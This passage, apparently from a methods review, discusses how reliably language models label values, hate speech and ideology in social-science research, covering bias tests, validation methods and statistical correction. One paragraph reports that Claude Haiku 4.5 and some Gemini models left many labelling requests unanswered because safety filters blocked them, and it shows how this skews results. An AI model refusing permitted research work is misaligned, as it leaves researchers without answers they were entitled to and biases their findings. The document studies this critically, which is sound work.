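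*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) found all three patterns in a test of small open models with 7 billion parameters each. The models labelled tweets that people had already labelled as offensive or not, hateful or not, and in favour of, against or neutral on abortion.

| | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets missed | 72.9% | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| Inoffensive tweets labelled offensive | 3.1% | 16.5% | 18.1% |
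| Hateful tweets missed | 31.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Other tweets labelled hateful | 23.9% | 60.4% | 53.3% |
| Tweets labelled as against abortion (human labels: 67.5%) | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

A researcher using Zephyr's labels would conclude that offensive language was rare. Mistral labeled three quarters of the tweets in the hate-speech set as hateful, while people labeled 43% of them that way. All three models made opposition to abortion look much weaker than it was.

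Zephyr estimated that 43% of the 500 tweets were hateful, which was correct only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285. These errors would not cancel out in a comparison of two groups if one group wrote most of the missed tweets and the other wrote most of the wrongly flagged ones.

Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Kotte tried one prompt that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a text-classification function and one that asked for brief reasoning. Asking for reasoning raised Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 53.9%, which was closer to the truth, but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%. The safety prompt lowered Mistral's estimate to 37.1%.

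Kotte acknowledges that the test does not show that alignment training is the cause, because the three models also differ in their original training data and design. The models may also have applied different definitions of hate speech, since the prompts did not define it. Many tweets oppose abortion without saying so directly, and a small model that misses the implication will choose "neutral" regardless of its alignment training. Larger models may make fewer such mistakes.

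Comparing a model before and after alignment training isolates the effect better, and the few such comparisons found little change. In the Rohingya study, the chat version of Llama 2 scored slightly below the base version, and both overused most codes. *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied several alignment methods to Llama 3 8B and repeated some of the tests on Mistral. The models' covert biases, including those related to African American English, were already present after the first stage of training, and no method or dataset changed them much. Alignment training may therefore influence labels less than its critics suppose, though neither study measured its effect on judgements of abortion or hate speech.

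In a possible exception, all 19 models in Törnberg's study rated people with Black or Arab names as more employable than people with white names in otherwise identical biographies, by an average of 3 and 8 points respectively. In experiments with human employers, applicants with minority names usually get fewer replies. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid this well-known form of discrimination and have overcorrected. Any such correction did not extend to dialect, since the same models rated writers of African American Vernacular English as less employable by 31 points. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, chat histories and explicit descriptions, and indicates that conclusions about a model's bias depend on which cue researchers use.

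Alignment training can also leave a text without a label. In Törnberg's experiment with names, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned only 70% of the requested answers, because safety filters blocked many questions about negative traits. In the experiment with dialect, three Gemini models returned between 75% and 80%. Törnberg left the missing answers out of the analysis. This is common, but it can distort a study of values. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are hostile and a model refuses to label half of the hostile ones. The hostile share of the labelled posts is then 100 out of 900, or 11% instead of 20%. Counting the refusals as not hostile lowers the share to 10%. A researcher should report how many texts in each group went unlabelled and have people label a sample of them.

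### Confusion between neighbouring values

"Every child deserves a school, wherever they are born" expresses universalism, but a model may label it as benevolence because it sounds kind. The 20 models that Chetvergov and colleagues studied made this mistake far more often than the reverse. A model that overuses "benevolence" will wrongly assign it to texts of every kind. To find which confusions occur more often than such general habits would produce, the researchers shuffled each model's errors 10,000 times, without changing how many errors it made on each value or how often it used each wrong label.

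Confusions between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle accounted for 51% of the real errors, compared with 24% in the shuffled data. Eight confusions, each mistaking one particular value for another, were more common than expected and recurred across models. To find out why, the team read 62 texts on which at least half of the models had made the same mistake. The examples in the table are invented.

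| Value in the text | Models' label | What the models missed | Example | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | The claim covers everyone | "Every child deserves a school, wherever they are born" | 23 |
| Conformity | Security | The rule matters in itself | "You wait at a red light because that's the law" | 11 |
| Security | Power | The control is for protection | "This street needs a police patrol at night" | 9 |
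| Stimulation | Hedonism | The appeal is novelty | "Paragliding was a joy, I'd never done anything like it" | 9 |
| Tradition | Conformity | The custom is inherited | "We fast because our grandparents fasted" | 8 |
| Achievement | Self-direction | The goal is success | "I taught myself and came top of the class" | 2 |

Most of these confusions ran mainly in one direction. The models labelled 16.5% of the conformity texts as security but only 1.9% of the security texts as conformity. They confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions, labelling 18.2% of the stimulation texts as hedonism and 14.5% of the hedonism texts as stimulation. Individual models differed widely from these averages. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. If a team switched from SOLAR to Granite halfway through a corpus,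 the people who wrote the texts would seem to shift from valuing stimulation to valuing hedonism. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families, so results for one version may not apply to the next.

Allowing more than one label per text would probably prevent many of these errors. The models ranked three values for each text, and when their first choice was wrong, the correct value was second or third 68% of the time. This rose to 88% when the models confused neighbouring values. Merging the ten values into Schwartz's four broad domains would help less, because 56% of the errors crossed from one domain to another. Together, these errors inflated Openness to Change, as GPT-4's labels did on VKontakte.

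The study may overstate the problem for a careful project, since its prompt did not define the values. Adding Schwartz's definitions of benevolence and universalism would address the largest error directly and would be easy to test. The reference labels also came from two other language models, so some "errors" could be those models' mistakes. Such mistakes don't seem to explain the pattern, because all eight confusions remained in the 611 texts for which both human annotators had independently chosen the reference label.

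### Language and culture

In 2023, Atari and colleagues reported that language models' answers most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. Ashwin and colleagues cited this as a reason to expect problems with the Rohingya interviews. The finding is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns early models and the opinions they produced, not the labels they assigned. A model could answer a survey as a typical American would and still recognize an appeal to tradition in a Bengali text.

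*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on labelling hate speech in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, without giving them solved examples. The models' judgements were biased and often unstable. Larger models were not reliably better, and smaller ones better suited to the task were often more consistent. People also find it hard to agree on what counts as hate speech in Bangla, so the language is only part of the difficulty.

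Some governments have paid for models in their own languages, partly hoping they would represent local speech better. Portugal released AMALIA, a 9-billion-parameter model, in July 2026. That same month, *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026) tested how well it recognizes authority, the moral foundation that concerns obedience, hierarchy and respect for those in power. The test used 748 Reddit comments translated from English into colloquial European Portuguese. The comments came from a collection labelled by six trained coders, according to *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025).

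With Portuguese instructions, AMALIA's F1 against the coders was .711, not far below the .753 and .770 of two much larger models. Pita wanted to know whether it had reached these labels by applying the theory. A comment that mentions a president and sounds angry contains the vocabulary of authority, but under the codebook it counts only if it takes a position on obedience or order, or judges the president as a holder of power. Pita therefore split the definition into separate yes/no questions, including these four:

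- Does the comment refer to someone in authority or to the social order?
- Does it take a stance for or against obedience, deference or order?
- Does it judge the conduct or fitness of someone in power?
- Does it defend or reject hierarchy, tradition or order as values?

The comment counts as expressing authority if the model answers yes to the fourth question, or yes to the first and to either the second or the third. If the model applies the theory, combining its answers should produce labels about as good as those it gives when it reads the whole definition at once. Pita calls the difference in F1 the recovery gap.

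| Model and language of instructions | F1, whole definition | F1, separate questions | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, Portuguese | .711 | .359 | .352 |
| AMALIA, English | .654 | .186 | .468 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | .770 | .649 | .121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, English | .753 | .725 | .028 |

AMALIA lost about half of its score when it had to answer the questions separately. GPT-OSS-120B lost almost nothing on the same Portuguese texts, so poor translation can't be the main explanation. Pita also examined 46 comments that AMALIA had labelled as authority although every coder had rejected that label. Another language model, Claude Fable 5, attributed 36 of these mistakes to superficial cues, such as general moral outrage or the mere presence of a powerful person. This evidence is weaker because two separate readings by the same model agreed only 63% of the time, and a third reading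 settled the differences.

The original scores were also close to what a program would get by answering yes every time. Half of the 748 comments were positive for authority, so such a program would have an F1 of .667. AMALIA scored slightly higher than that with Portuguese instructions and slightly lower with English ones.

The gap does not prove that AMALIA relied on shortcuts. AMALIA answered yes to the first question for only 18% of the comments, though the coders found that half of them expressed authority. A small model may handle such abstract questions badly, however it applies the full definition. Size could also explain the difference between the models, since the others have 70 and 120 billion parameters and Pita did not test a small model trained mainly on English.

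The study is also weak evidence of how well models handle cultural differences. The comments were translated from posts on a site dominated by Americans, with the original people and parties left in, and the labels came from the English versions. A model could pass this test and still misunderstand how Portuguese people talk about priests, bosses or the dictatorship that ended in 1974. Testing that would require posts by Portuguese writers and labels from Portuguese coders. A researcher comparing tradition in Lisbon and London would need the same kind of test in both places, to get an error rate for each.

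### Comparison with human coders

People are biased too, so a biased model may still be better than the coders it replaces. In the Austrian experiment, which allows the most direct comparison, party names affected the models more strongly than they affected the ten coders, and even a moderate party's name affected the models. The experiment with human coders was smaller, so it could have missed an effect as weak as the one the People's Party's name had on the models, but probably not one as strong as the Social Democrats' name had. Van der Velden and colleagues also found little sign that Dutch and American participants' own politics affected how they understood a party's position.

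For most other biases, researchers lack a fair comparison between models and people. Törnberg did not ask people to rate the same biographies and dialect texts, and they might well have shown similar prejudices. Ashwin and colleagues treated the sociologists' labels as correct, so if the sociologists shared a bias, a model without it would be marked wrong for disagreeing with them.

A model's agreement with people can improve while a bias gets worse, so a higher F1 score doesn't rule out bias. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, used 1,265 news articles that experts had labelled as left, centre or right. Further training on such labels raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from .50 to .72, but the model's labels now depended partly on the tone of the article. More positive coverage of social issues such as immigration and abortion moved them to the left, and more positive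 coverage of Donald Trump's presidency moved them to the right. The experts' labels showed no significant effect of tone. The shifts in the model's labels were small. A one-point rise in tone, on a scale from −1 to 1, moved them by about 2% of the distance between two categories.

Even if a model were no more biased than a typical coder, its bias would be harder to remove by averaging. Suppose each coder overstates or understates one party's appeals to tradition by about 10 percentage points, and the coders' biases are unrelated. Their errors will partly cancel, so the average of ten coders will typically be wrong by about 3 points (10 ÷ √10). The average of ten runs of one equally biased model will still be wrong by about 10 points, because every run has the same bias. Repeated runs of the Llama models on the Austrian statements gave almost identical labels.

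Using ten different models reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. If *r* is the correlation between the leanings of any two labellers, the typical error of the average of *n* labellers is 10 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). With a correlation of .8, the typical error is about 9 points for ten models, compared with 10 for one. Models often lean the same way. In Törnberg's study, all 19 rated the dialect texts as less professional, and 18 rated them as more toxic. Mixing models would do more to reduce the confusion between stimulation and hedonism, where SOLAR and Granite made opposite mistakes.

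Human coders' biases are not fully independent either. The Austrian coders shared expectations about the Greens and the Freedom Party, and adding ten more coders from the same country would not have removed this shared bias. But the Social Democrats' name shifted the coders' labels in both directions, and those shifts largely cancelled out, while GPT-4o's shifts were all in one direction.

A model's bias can also affect a whole field if many teams use the same model. They may all report the same false difference between parties, and each new study will seem to confirm the earlier ones. When teams hire different coders instead, a bias in one study may be missing from the next, and the conflicting results give researchers a reason to look for it.

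A model's bias is easier to measure than a person's. A researcher can give a model the same speech under five party names and compare the labels, because each request is independent of the others. A human coder would remember the speech, so Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer could show each coder only one version of every statement.

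## Testing whether the labels measure the value

Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, argues that agreement with human annotators makes a model a reliable coder but does not show that it measures the construct, because the model may reach the right code through something that merely tends to accompany the construct. For example, a model might label a post as tradition whenever it mentions a church, a grandparent or a national holiday. If most posts that express tradition mention one of these and most other posts don't, the model could match a careful coder on 90% of a sample. Yet it would wrongly label "My grandmother just got her first tattoo" as tradition and miss a post about a blacksmith who makes nails the way the village always has.

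Agreement is still good evidence, because a model that had picked up nothing related to tradition could not match the coder much more often than chance. But the evidence covers only the kind of text in the sample. The same model could do much worse on posts by people who keep up family customs without going to church, and its earlier 90% agreement would not show this. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the thing it is named after, and establishing it takes several kinds of evidence.

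### Five tests for a measure of tradition

A measure of a value should cover everything in the value's definition. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) calls this content validity and gives the example of a measure of how safe people feel in their neighbourhood, which might cover crime alone or traffic and missing pavements as well. Schwartz's definition of tradition includes daily prayer, but also a family's way of making dumplings or a regional costume. A researcher can collect thirty posts of each kind and calculate the recall for each separately. If the model finds 27 of the posts about prayer but only 10 of those about family cooking, it is measuring something closer to religiosity. The collection should also include posts that only sound traditional, such as a complaint about a traditional savings account, to check that the model doesn't count them.

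The labels should also relate to other measures as the theory predicts. Users who often express tradition should express conformity and security more than most people do, and stimulation less. The VKontakte labels roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle. But this is weaker evidence for a language model than for a questionnaire, because the model's training text probably included descriptions of the theory. If one prompt names all ten values, the model may assign neighbouring values together because it has learned that the theory groups them. Asking about each value in a separate request, with its definition but not its name, would reduce this risk.

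To see whether the model separates tradition from other values, a researcher can hold the topic fixed and change only the motive:

- "We fast because our grandparents fasted" (tradition)
- "We fast because the neighbours would talk if we didn't" (conformity)
- "We're fasting this year to try something new" (stimulation)

A model that labels all three as tradition is detecting fasting rather than the value. A single post can express opposed values, as when someone adds chilli to an inherited recipe, so the labels for opposed values should usually appear in different posts but can sometimes appear in the same one.

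Another test compares groups whose values should differ. Posts from a folk-dance society, for example, should express tradition more often than posts from a skydiving club. This test takes an afternoon and can expose a badly broken measure, such as the Reddit classifier that scored a forum for monarchists as hostile to tradition. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model that labels posts by inferring which club they came from will also pass. The test is harder to pass if the club's name and obvious vocabulary are removed, or if it compares members of the same club who differ in how much they care about its customs.

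Finally, a score has to mean the same thing in every language and period under study. Suppose 20% of posts express tradition in both 2010 and 2025, but the model finds 80% of them in the older posts and 60% in the newer ones, where people write about customs in slang and captions. If it labels no other posts as tradition, the measured share falls from 16% to 12% even though the true share hasn't changed. Researchers need human labels from both years to detect this error. To test whether the language itself affects the model, they can have people translate 200 posts and check that the labels stay the same. Testing whether the model understands local customs also requires posts and coders from each country.

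### Why consistency is not correctness

A model can make the same mistake every time it labels a text, so the stable labels that many researchers treat as a good sign may still be wrong. GPT-3.5's labels for VKontakte posts had a kappa of .95 across three runs, but they agreed with the experts' labels no better than crowd workers' labels did. Asirvatham and colleagues rewrote GABRIEL's standard prompt in 100 styles, from terse to mock-Shakespearean. Across ten attributes of presidential speeches, the ratings from the rewritten prompts had average correlations of .76 to .98 with the standard ones, so the wording of the prompt mattered little for those attributes. But if the model misunderstood an attribute in the same way under every wording, this test would not detect it.

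Inconsistency between runs is more informative than consistency. If a model changes its answer on a third of the posts when it is run again, at least one of the two labels for each of those posts must be wrong.

A language model can apply a label consistently and still get it wrong, as an example in Hansen's *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (2026) shows. Hansen gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage from a bank's annual filing about how a market downturn could hurt the bank's clients. The model labelled the passage as discussing investments, which Hansen counts as wrong. It then wrote 100 new passages that were supposed to discuss investments, and gave all 100 the same label.

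### Removing the relevant content

Asirvatham and colleagues call a measurement direct if it depends on the relevant content of the text. In shortcut inference, the model instead guesses the label from a correlated cue. It might, for example, rate a speech as friendly to the environment because the speaker belongs to a left-wing party. To find out whether GPT does this, they use a test called signal stripping, in which they remove the relevant content, leave everything else in place and have GPT rate the text again. A direct measurement should fall to about zero, while a guess based on the speaker's party should hardly change.

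For the cleanest version of their test, the researchers had GPT write 1,000 campaign speeches for members of Britain's Labour Party, with instructions to leave out the environment, and 1,000 separate paragraphs in favour of protecting it. The speeches averaged 93.5 out of 100 for support for the environment with one of these paragraphs added, and 2.2 without. GPT rated them almost equally left-wing in both cases (97.1 and 93.8), so it was not inferring a position on the environment from the speaker's politics.

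The second version used real material that GPT found on the web and compiled into a report on business regulation in each US county. GPT then cut every passage it could find about the environment but left in the county's name and its other rules. Ratings for strict environmental regulation fell by 81%, while ratings for high business taxes changed by less than 10%. Some of the remaining 19% came from passages that GPT had failed to cut.

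The team proposes a correction for incomplete stripping. Let *y* be the original rating, *s* the rating after stripping and *r* a rating of how much relevant content is left. Regressing *s* on *r* across all documents gives a slope, *δ*, which estimates how much each point of leftover content adds to the stripped rating. The corrected rating is *y* − *s* + *δr*. If a county scores 70 before stripping and 13 afterwards, with *r* at 20 and *δ* at .5, the leftover passages account for 10 of the 13 points. The other 3 count as inference and are subtracted, so the corrected rating is 67. The corrected ratings followed the originals closely (R² = .86), and Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that the correction may be unnecessary.

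A researcher could run the same test for tradition by deleting every reference to custom from users' posts and checking whether the scores fall sharply. This would work well for detecting a model that gives high scores to anyone who sounds rural or religious, but it would miss three other kinds of problem.

The most serious problem comes from using one model for every step. If GPT doesn't classify a grandmother's recipes as tradition, it won't cut or score them. The stripped score will then be close to zero, and the measure will pass even though it has missed a large part of the value. GPT also rated the leftover content in the county reports. If it tends to infer environmental rules in liberal counties, that tendency could affect both *r* and *s*, and the correction would then hide the inference it is meant to remove. Having people mark the relevant passages in even a hundred documents would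 provide a check that doesn't depend on GPT.

Stripping also tests the model on texts that don't mention the attribute, but shortcuts may matter most when a text is vague. A model could correctly score a speech that never mentions immigration as zero and still rely on the speaker's party to interpret an ambiguous remark. Swapping party names in vague sentences, as in the Austrian experiment, tests for this directly.

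The last problem is that values are harder to remove from a text than policies. A researcher can delete a paragraph about wind farms and leave the rest intact, but a post about teaching one's daughter an old song may express tradition in every line, so removing the tradition would mean deleting the whole post.

### Memorized texts and memorized labels

A model may have been trained on the texts it is labelling, or even on their published labels. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, call this overlap training leakage. To test for it, they gave GPT-4o the first half of each description of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked it to complete the rest. It completed 344 word for word. When they did the same with 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, it completed 60. Telling the model to ignore anything it had learned after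 the date in question made little difference. It then completed 330 bill descriptions and 73 headlines.

These counts are a rough guide. Bill descriptions are formulaic, so a model could guess the endings of some it had never seen. But Ludwig and colleagues point out that a model can benefit from having seen a text without being able to recite it.

They also report that GPT-4o predicted from the description alone whether a bill would pass, and was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Always predicting failure would have been right more often, 92.6% and 94.0% of the time, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate. The completions are therefore much better evidence of leakage than the predictions.

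Asirvatham and colleagues tested whether remembered labels make GPT seem more accurate than it is. They divided their public datasets into those posted online before each model's training cutoff and those posted after it. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the later datasets, but no model's accuracy differed significantly between the two groups. GPT-5-mini, which has much less room to store facts, also did nearly as well as GPT-5. Accuracy in predicting film scores from the text of reviews did not drop after the cutoff either.

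So GPT may well have memorized some texts without relying on memorized labels. Memorized labels are the bigger worry for most value studies, since a coder who has heard a famous speech before can still code it properly. But the check compares averages over hundreds of datasets, so it could miss heavy memorization of one well-known collection. The datasets posted later may also have been easier or have appeared elsewhere first. Asirvatham and colleagues consider an earlier release possible but unlikely to matter, because they found little sign of one in a sample they inspected.

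The influence of a model's knowledge of later events is harder to rule out. In a 2024 study that Ludwig and colleagues cite, Sarkar and Vafa asked Llama 2 to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019. The model mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases. A model may also label a Ukrainian's 2013 post about folk songs as defiant when nobody would have seen it that way at the time. Asirvatham and colleagues found no such effect in a test on invented earnings calls, but invented companies have no later history that the model could have learned.

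The surest way to avoid testing a model on texts it saw in training is to use an open model with fixed weights and study only texts published after its release. Confidential texts, such as unpublished interviews, are also safe if nobody ever put them online. Neither option is available to a historian studying past speeches in Congress, but labels that the research team makes by hand after the model's release cannot have been in the training data. If the team draws the labelled speeches at random from the whole corpus, the measured accuracy will be right for that corpus even if the model has memorized some of the speeches. It may not hold for a new corpus of obscure speeches.

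### Rebuilding a text from its label

All the tests of accuracy so far need human labels or some other standard. Hansen offers a method for cases in which researchers have no labels they trust. The idea is that a correct label should help a model to write something similar to the original text. Applied to a post that a model has labelled as tradition, it works like this:

1. The model receives the label and a broad description of the post's subject, style and length, and writes 100 new posts.
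2. A second program, an embedding model, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between two lists is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing.
3. The researcher averages the similarity between the original post and the 100 new ones.
4. To set a pass mark, the model writes more posts from the same label, and the researcher measures how similar each of these is to the others. The label fails if the original's average falls among the lowest 5% of these results.

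Claude labelled the bank's passage about market downturns as negative in tone, and this label passed, with an average similarity of .623 against a pass mark of .620. The label "investments" failed, with an average of .545 against a pass mark of .590. The method therefore detected a mistake that had been hidden by the consistency of the model's answers.

The first of two preliminary checks against circular reasoning has the model label the texts it has just written, and at least 90% must get the label they were written to match. When Hansen replaced three grades of tone with five, the model recovered the label "mostly negative" from only 7% of the news passages and 5% of the Reddit comments it had written for that label. A study of neighbouring values could use this check alone to test whether a model distinguishes tradition from conformity at all.

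The second check requires texts written from different labels to differ in meaning. As Hansen describes it, the threshold comes from repeating the same comparison between the same two labels, so even labels that produce nearly identical texts would usually pass. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, every pair of labels in the detailed results passed. The "negative" and "mostly negative" versions of the bank's passage counted as distinct, even though they were more similar to each other (.639) than the original was to its own "negative" versions (.620). A stricter check would test whether a post is more similar to the "tradition" versions than to the "conformity" ones.

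Hansen also tried the full method on 200 sentences from financial news that several people had labelled as positive, neutral or negative for investors. The annotators had all agreed on half of the sentences and had split on the rest. The preliminary checks ruled out 34 sentences. Among those that remained, 82% of the labels passed where the annotators had agreed, and 92% matched the human label. Where the annotators had split, 68% passed and 65% matched. These totals look similar for the two standards. Combining Hansen's counts for the two groups shows how often the standards agreed about the same sentence.

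| | Passed Hansen's test | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's label matched the human label | 104 | 26 | 130 |
| Model's label differed | 21 | 15 | 36 |

The test passed 80% of the labels that people supported and 58% of those they rejected. Hansen argues that the model was right in some of the disputed cases. For example, people labelled a sentence about €30 million in restructuring costs as neutral, and the model labelled it as negative, which seems the better answer for an investor. Even allowing for such cases, these pass rates make the test a weak filter.

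A deeper weakness of the method is that the same model labels the text and writes new text from the labels. Hansen concedes that the method misses errors that cancel out, as when a model swaps two labels in both tasks, but considers such errors highly unlikely. For values they seem quite likely. Hansen defends the method by arguing that a model uses the same learned representations for both tasks, so it would carry a misunderstanding from one to the other. For example, a model might make the common mistake of labelling "Every child deserves a school, wherever they are born" as benevolence. Asked to write about benevolence and schools, it would then produce pleas for children in distant countries. These resemble the original sentence, so the wrong label passes the test.

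Using a different model to write the new texts would help only if that model did not make the same mistake. Hansen also notes that a model may refuse to write hate speech that it can recognize, and that a vague description of the original can make a correct label fail. The method is probably most useful for choosing which texts a person should read first.

### When the human labels are wrong

Hansen does without human labels because they are often poor. Annotators get tired, lose attention and change their standards as they learn the task. Some use language models to do the work, and Hansen cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers did so. Comparing a model with labels made this way partly means comparing it with another model.

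This objection limits what agreement with human labels can show. Suppose the human labels for tradition, present or absent, are right for 90% of posts, and the model agrees with them on 90%. If every disagreement is a human mistake, the model is right every time. If the model repeats all the human mistakes and adds its own, it is right only 80% of the time. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a model that copied every human label, including the errors, would reach 100% agreement but be right for only 90% of posts.

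Researchers can test labels against an outcome that doesn't depend on any annotator. Asirvatham and colleagues, for example, compared GPT's ratings with county credit scores, which make a good test because they came out after the model's training. Their comparison with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values, is less convincing. GPT's ratings of national opinion matched the survey well, but GPT read no texts for this test and the survey's results were already public. To test labels for tradition, a researcher might compare them with the share of religious weddings in each region, using figures published after the model's release. A match would support using the labels to compare regions, but a mismatch wouldn't prove them wrong, since people can marry in church to please their parents and never write about custom.

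Expert adjudication is better for single posts. Suppose the model and the human coders disagree on 60 of 500 posts. Two experts use the codebook to choose between the two labels for each of these posts, without knowing which label came from the model. They might side with the model on 25 posts and with the coders on 20, and find that the codebook allows either label for the other 15. The model is then no worse than the coders where they disagree, and the 15 ambiguous posts show which rule needs rewriting. The experts should also review some of the 440 posts on which the model and the coders agreed, mixed in with the others, so that they can catch mistakes that both share.

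Labeling texts by hand also helps researchers define the value, a benefit missing from the objection. Desai and colleagues recommend that researchers label some texts themselves and discuss their disagreements, because this shows them what the construct covers. A team that has argued over whether a vegan Christmas dinner expresses tradition will write a better definition than one that has only compared scores.

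### Validation in leading journals

Desai and colleagues examined how often researchers do any of this. They screened 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight leading journals in political science, sociology, psychology and general behavioural science. In 27 papers, none of them from the three sociology journals, they found 50 tasks for which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept. All but three of the tasks involved labelling or coding data.

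The papers reported no validation for 8 of the 50 tasks, and 5 of those 8 supplied data for the paper's main analysis. One team had a model label news headlines for four concepts but checked the labels for only the most important one. For 28 of the other 42 tasks, researchers relied on a single kind of evidence, nearly always a comparison with existing labels or another measure of the same concept.

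The comparisons were often weak. In 16 tasks, researchers compared the model with other software, such as a word list. When they used an off-the-shelf tool, they usually hadn't checked that it worked for their texts. Some papers used human labels without reporting how far the annotators agreed. Others reported only raw agreement, which can include chance matches, or a correlation, which can miss a consistent bias.

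The prompts also rarely defined the concept in detail. For 29 tasks, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase, and only 4 tasks had a prompt that said what to include and exclude. Desai and colleagues don't think the prompt always needs a detailed definition, since long definitions can make a model less accurate. But researchers need one somewhere, because without it they cannot say which posts about custom a measure of tradition should find.

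These papers are early uses of a new method, and some researchers may have run checks they didn't report. There are too few papers to compare fields or years, but they show that reviewers at good journals have accepted very little evidence that the labels measure the value. In one study, people labeled 50 of the 68,000 posts. If 2% of the posts in a corpus like that expressed tradition, a random sample of 50 would contain about one of them, and the estimate of the model's recall would depend on whether the model labeled that post correctly.

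## Drawing statistical conclusions from model labels

Suppose a researcher collects 5,000 posts from each of two groups to find out which one expresses tradition more often. Both groups actually express it equally often, in 1,000 posts each (20%). A language model finds 80% of those posts in both groups, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other posts in group A and 10% in group B, perhaps because people in group B mention their grandparents more.

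| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that express tradition | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Those the model finds | 800 | 800 |
| Other posts it wrongly flags | 200 | 400 |
| Total it reports | 1,000 (20%) | 1,200 (24%) |
| Posts with the correct label | 4,600 (92%) | 4,400 (88%) |

The model's labels show a gap of four percentage points where there is none. Researchers usually judge a gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that random sampling causes in an estimate. For two shares *p* and *q*, each from *n* posts, the formula is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). Here it gives .0083, so the gap is almost five standard errors wide, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 500,000 studies. But the formula accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the model labeled every post correctly.

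### Correcting the gap with human labels

To correct the gap, the researcher needs some human labels from both groups:

1. People label 500 randomly chosen posts from each group, without seeing the model's labels.
2. For each of these posts, the researcher subtracts the model's label from the human one, counting "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0. The result is 1 if the model missed the value, −1 if it wrongly flagged the post and 0 if the two agree.
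3. The researcher averages these differences within each group and adds the average to the share that the model reports for the group's other 4,500 posts.

As a formula:

corrected share = average model label (4,500 posts) + average of human label − model label (500 posts)

In group A, the 500 posts should contain about 20 that the model missed and 20 that it wrongly flagged, so the average difference is 0 and the share stays at 20%. In group B, they should contain about 20 missed posts and 40 wrongly flagged ones, so the average difference is −20 ÷ 500, or −.04, which lowers the share from 24% to 20%. This removes the false gap between the groups, apart from chance variation in which posts people labeled.

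That luck now dominates the standard error. The human-minus-model differences have a variance of .080 in group A and .118 in group B, and the model's labels have variances of .160 and .182. The two parts of the formula use different posts, so their variances add:

√(.160/4,500 + .080/500 + .182/4,500 + .118/500) = .022

The researcher could also compare the two groups using only the human labels. That comparison is unbiased too, with a standard error of √(.160/500 + .160/500), or .025. Adding the model's labels therefore helps only about as much as adding 180 human labels per group would.

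The corrected standard error is more than two and a half times the original .0083, which understated the uncertainty. The corrected study would detect a real gap of four points only about 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the human labels alone. In a much larger corpus, detecting such a gap 80% of the time would take roughly 1,000 human labels per group with the correction and 1,700 without it.

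### Why high accuracy is not enough

Ludwig and colleagues show that the same problem arises in any regression. If the value is the outcome, the bias equals the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the explanatory variable. In the example, the model overstates the share by 0 in group A and by .04 in group B, so the bias is .04. A model could be close to correct on every text and still bias the result if its small errors correlate with the variable under study. Only a model that makes no errors would be safe for every research question, so Ludwig and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure the errors on a validation sample from their own corpus.

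*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses a simulation to show that more accurate labels can produce a worse estimate of an effect. The simulation contained 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. Three simulated annotators labeled the records for the side effect. One was right 85% of the time and made its errors at random, which shrank the estimated coefficient to .62. The other two were right about 94% of the time, but one missed more cases among patients who took the drug and the other missed more among those who did not. Their estimates were .37 and 1.43, both further from the true value than the first annotator's.

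Errors also distort results when the value is the explanatory variable, even if error rates are the same for every group. Suppose that posts expressing tradition get 30 likes on average and other posts get 10. Of the 1,000 posts that the model flags in group A, 800 express tradition and 200 do not, so the flagged posts average 26 likes. The 4,000 unflagged posts average 11, because 200 of them express tradition. The measured difference is 15 likes instead of the true 20. Researchers can also correct this with a validation sample, though the formula is longer.

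To test how much the choice of model and prompt matters, Ludwig and colleagues had five GPT models, with nine prompts each, label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for the company. They then used the labels to explain the company's share returns. For ten-day returns, the middle 90% of the coefficients for good news ran from −1.6 to 1.2. A negative coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that good news lowered share prices, because the regression also included the model's rating of how big the news was. But a researcher who tried only one of the 45 combinations would not have known how much the coefficient varied.

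The team did the same with the policy topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress, and the results were less alarming. They estimated 15 relationships, such as whether Democrats sponsored more health bills. The middle 90% of estimates ran from clearly negative to clearly positive for only one of the 15. The estimated sizes still varied a great deal. For example, the estimated effect of a Democratic sponsor on the chance that a bill concerned health ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

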